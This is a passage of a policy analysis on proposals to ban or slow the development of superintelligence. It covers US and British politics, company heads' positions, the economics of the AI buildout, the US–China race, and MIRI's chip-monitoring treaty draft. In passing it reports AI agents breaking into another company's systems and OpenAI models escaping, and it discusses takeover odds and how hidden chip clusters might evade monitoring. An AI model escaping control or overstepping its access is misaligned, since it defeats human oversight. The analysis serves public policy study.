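The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, doubts the danger itself. Its founder, Robert Atkinson, argued in 2016 in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that such fears were unfounded and could lead governments to hold back a technology with large economic and social benefits. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems, so his argument about risk needs more defence now, but his point about lost benefits does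 not depend on that incident.

Libertarians, as in the Reason article, object mainly to the reach of the law. They can oppose it without believing that superintelligence would be safe, because Congress might send people to prison for working on software that is already in common use.

The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It wants one light set of national rules in place of many state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who sponsored an AI safety law in the New York legislature. Bores lost a congressional primary in June 2026, although other candidates and local issues may also have contributed to his defeat. At the Assembly, Sanders called on the heads of AI companies to stop paying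 for campaigns against candidates who want "serious guardrails".

The funds did worse in the general election. Newsroom America reports that supporters of AI, including Elon Musk, got almost nothing for their spending. Since Republicans lost almost everywhere, it is hard to say how much of this failure had to do with AI. The money may still discourage some members of Congress from sponsoring a bill, given what happened to Bores.

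### Company heads who want to slow down

The heads of two leading AI companies have moved closer to the campaigners than the political funds might suggest. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would do the same. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites both remarks to argue that the industry itself sees the need to slow down.

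In September, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. On the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, company heads were also urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he described the restrictions he supports in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

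Amodei's plan would let development continue, with interruptions of a few months. Sanders and Casar would stop development until Congress had created a department and that department had written its rules, which could easily take years. After that, they would still not allow anyone to develop superintelligence. Casar said that some people in the industry had also objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

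Campaigners have reasons to distrust the companies' support. The Sanders office points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each once promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour those promises. Casar said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sacks, by contrast, distrusts the companies because he thinks they want the rules too much. Testing and paperwork do cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Even so, Amodei is asking for a government power that could stop his own company's most important projects, so it seems unlikely that he only wants to hinder competitors.

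When DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, it expected to sell the substitutes. The AI companies still plan to build superintelligence and are asking to do it more slowly, so their support will help people who want testing and delays more than people who want a ban.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British government has also chosen rules over a ban. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

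A promise to keep humans in control could rule out superintelligence if the Statement's signers are right that nobody knows how to control it. But a government that trusted its own companies to control superintelligence could sign the same promise and keep developing it. Burnham has not proposed a British law to settle the question, and has indicated that international principles should come first.

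## How superintelligence differs from the four technologies

The earlier restrictions required little sacrifice, and the United States could adopt most of them without waiting for a rival. Neither is true of restrictions on superintelligence. However, inspectors might find superintelligence easier to police than germ weapons, because the computers that train advanced AI are expensive and hard to hide.

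### The money at stake

American chemical and biological weapons programmes together cost about $350 million a year in 1969, or roughly $3 billion at today's prices. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is now about $840 billion a year (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). That is about 2.5% of the country's output. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3% (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*).

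Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) account for much of this. Their capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations would bring in. He projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres between 2025 and 2032, which would be a bigger boom, relative to the economy, than those in canals, railways or electrification. The companies increasingly rely on outside finance, so banks, private lenders and infrastructure funds would also lose money if the boom ended.

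The economy as a whole depends on AI less than these sums suggest. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman found that data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the rise in share prices brought the effect to 0.6%. If the boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a gloomier International Monetary Fund scenario, in which disappointment with AI reduces world output by about 1.2% over two years.

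A country could probably afford to stop, then, but a few companies would bear much of the loss. Furman calculates that seven of them account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Few contractors had much to lose when Nixon closed the germ weapons programme. The biotechnology lobby is a closer parallel, because it helped to defeat the full cloning ban in defence of treatments that did not yet exist. Much of the value expected from AI has not yet appeared either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds only small effects on productivity and jobs so far.

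Grace and Browne would answer that a system its builders cannot control is worth little to them, whatever they have spent on it. The force of this depends on how likely the builders think they are to lose control. Suppose a company would gain G from a superintelligence it controlled and lose L from one it did not, and puts the chance of losing control at p. If nobody else could build one, the company should go ahead only when:

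- (1 − p) × G > p × L
- which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from an AI takeover would be 99 times the gain from building superintelligence without one, building is worth the risk only when the probability of takeover is below 1%. Ball estimates that probability at 0.01% and Tegmark at 90%, so they could agree about the stakes and still disagree about whether to build.

Some company heads give figures well above 1%. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25% (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). His company carries on anyway, and so does Elon Musk's, although Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. If he is right, staying out would mean giving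 up the gains while still facing the risk. The argument that superintelligence is worthless to its makers is therefore much stronger for them as a group than for any one of them.

### A rival a few months behind

Nixon did not need Soviet agreement to give up germ weapons because the United States still had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons might not make up for forgoing superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hardly anyone thought a foreign country would gain an advantage by being first to pursue cloning or germline editing.

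The United States has a short lead over China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put the Chinese lag at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. That time might now be only half as long, although a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be worse at real work.

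Chinese officials warn about AI but do not want to slow it down. On 14 September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering" would only disrupt the world's efforts to govern AI (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, Xinhua, 2026). That same weekend, China's minister of state security had published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

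Xi has taken a similar position with Trump. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official account by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's statement does not commit China to a ban, and Burnham's proposed compact would not commit its signers to one either.

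Each government nevertheless has reason to fear that the other will lose control of an AI. One that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could damage the United States as easily as one from an American laboratory, and a Communist Party worried about its hold on power has little reason to welcome either. The two governments have already acted on part of this fear. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. In November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

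Fear of the other side can also be a reason to go faster. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government will prefer a joint halt to a race only if it believes that nobody, including its own engineers, could control a superintelligence. Even then, it would want proof that the other side had stopped.

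### What inspectors could check

Iklé's reasoning about germ weapons implies that a treaty on a technology as valuable as superintelligence would need strong verification. The most detailed proposal for such verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe.

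The full draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets its limits in floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer does while training a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all.

The upper limit on training computation is low. Two models released in 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and the American gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but could not put more than 10²³ operations into improving them.

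A training run leaves no trace that a satellite can see, so the inspectors would follow the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, so the largest unmonitored group could do:

- 16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the lower limit
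- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years, to reach the upper one

Real chips never run at full speed for long, so cheating would take longer than it would at full speed. Someone with a small hidden cluster could break the monitoring rule in a few weeks but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start their count there. Scher and colleagues would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, informers and intelligence work. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and it would be far harder to conceal than the laboratories where the Soviet Union grew anthrax. To tell whether a chip owner was running an existing model or training a new one, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Devices built into the chips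 might later do some of this checking, but Scher and colleagues describe that technology as immature.

Chip controls may get harder to enforce. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Bessent said China was ordering few of them while it built up its own chip industry. He thought China was many years behind, but if it catches up, inspectors will have to count chips from a supply chain that the United States does not influence.

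Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and would fall below the upper limit a few months later. To keep the same safety margin, inspectors would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible. A sudden advance could be worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computing power by a factor of seven.

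Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Scientists could not develop or publish methods that advance general AI, and developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. No treaty discussed so far goes that far, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not restrict research at all. The research restrictions would also be the hardest part to check, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Yet in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

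Such inspections would also revive the objections that nearly defeated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that a government might abuse its power to track researchers and computers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. Conservatives who distrust technology companies may accept that argument but still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

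### Naming the thing to be banned

The past bans mostly prohibited an act or an object made for a certain purpose, while the current proposals would restrict future machines based on what they could do.

| Measure | What it names | What an official would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose | Purpose |
| Protocol IV | Lasers designed to blind | Purpose |
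| British cloning law, 2001 | Placing in a woman an embryo made without fertilisation | A medical procedure |
| US embryo rider | A trial of embryos with deliberate heritable changes | An application to the FDA |
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Ability |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that could disempower humanity, or match people across a broad range of tasks | Ability |
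| MIRI draft treaty | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Ability, then computing power |

A doctor knows whether he has placed an embryo in a womb, but nobody can be sure what an AI system will be able to do until someone has trained it, and by then a ban on training has failed. Scher and colleagues deal with this by adding a legal presumption. Anyone who trains a model beyond the computing limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, whatever the model turns out to do. This replaces a hard question with one that an official can answer from records, much as Congress did in the embryo rider when it deemed certain applications never to have been received.

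A simple test also catches harmless systems. Scher and colleagues quote Protocol IV as a precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads, but consider its wording too narrow for AI because it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence by accident. They would therefore forbid any activity that "materially" advances towards superintelligence. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

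Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing. In September, the White House announced that the United States and China would call AI in general "super intelligence", his preferred term. If a law against superintelligence used the term this way, it would ban all AI, including chess programs. After the November summit, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with interest but had not discussed its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

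Negotiators protected rangefinders in 1995, and Britain protected research cloning in 2001. A ban on superintelligence could similarly protect some useful AI. The MIRI draft exempts self-driving cars and other systems built for one application, and it lets people keep existing general models. Under it, a hospital could still use an AI that reads scans, and a programmer could still use today's coding assistant.

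But the exception would not cover next year's better general model, which is the product companies most want to sell. The ability to blind people doesn't make a rangefinder work better, and scientists can take stem cells from a cloned embryo without placing one in a womb. General AI, however, becomes more useful by becoming more capable across many tasks, which is also the path to superintelligence. Supporters of a ban could spare more of the industry by setting the limit closer to superintelligence, but they would then be relying on a guess about how much computing power is safe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows the safe amount.

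An alliance against superintelligence could split over what to ban, as Congress did over research cloning. Some members might want to allow the next generation of models, while others might believe that a ban that allowed them would be worthless.

### How long bans take

| Restriction | Proposed | Binding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons treaty | July 1969 | 1975 | About 6 years |
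| Blinding laser treaty | 1973 | 1998; in the US, 2009 | 25 years; in the US, 36 |
| US law against cloning | By February 1998 | Never | More than 28 years so far |
| British law against reproductive cloning | November 2001, after a court ruling | December 2001 | 19 days |
| US embryo rider | June 2015 | December 2015 | 6 months |
| Treaty against superintelligence | By August 2025 | Not yet | More than 15 months so far |

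A treaty proposed in August 2025 would take effect in 2031 if it moved at the pace of the biological weapons treaty, or in 2050 if it moved at the pace of the laser protocol.

Governments may not have that much time to act on AI. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts' median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research, which ranged from 2028 to 2033. Research might then speed up sharply. Some forecasters have since come to expect this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. These forecasts may be wrong by years, but the laser protocol's timetable would be fast enough only if most of them were badly wrong.

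A late ban would also be harder to enforce. If a company had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone who could run a copy, as well as everyone who could train a new one. Chips would have spread further by then, and states might have built secret data centres.

On the other hand, the long delays in the table mostly reflect a lack of interest or votes, since governments rarely took long to write the rules once they wanted them. A frightening accident could make them act quickly on AI too. OpenAI's escaped models led to a bipartisan bill within days, although Congress has not passed it. But governments acted quickly when they were giving up things that few people valued or forbidding things that nobody could yet do. They have no comparable record of stopping an industry as large as AI at short notice.

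Scher and colleagues also suggest that, before governments agree on a full ban, countries could start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then move to binding limits as trust and concern grow. The new channel for AI incidents could be one such measure, though CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs.

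### Which kind of rule would fit

A yearly rider is the easiest of the four forms to pass and would probably achieve the least. It needs a friendly subcommittee and a spending bill that the president does not want to veto. The embryo rider blocks a permission that clinics need, but an AI company needs no federal permission to train a model. A rider could stop agencies from paying for work on superintelligence, but the companies are spending private money. If Congress first made a licence or test compulsory, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, a later rider could block the responsible agency from approving the most dangerous systems.

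An executive order needs only the president's approval, which is why Bannon favours it. Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme by order because the government owned the factories. Clinton could restrain cloning by withholding money because so much biology depended on federal grants. A president has less power over companies that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars. He can still set terms for military use and federal purchases, and control exports. In November, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Trump would have to change his mind before he used such powers to stop superintelligence at home, and the next president could cancel the order.

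Congress would need a statute to restrict private companies properly. The statute could require a licence for large training runs, fund inspectors and set prison terms. The bill would have to survive a Senate filibuster and a possible veto. Many members would hesitate to pass a bill that simply required American companies to stop, since it would not bind China. They might find it easier to support one whose strictest limits took effect only when the president certified that China had adopted equivalent limits. Hassabis and Amodei have set a similar condition for slowing down.

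Of the four, only a treaty could bind China too, so it fits the problem best. It is also the most demanding, because a president would have to negotiate it, Xi would have to accept inspections, and, on early projections, at least 11 Republican senators would have to consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention won 29 Republican votes in the Senate in 1997, but the Joint Chiefs and the industry it regulated supported it. The heads of the AI companies, by contrast, have so far asked only to go more slowly.
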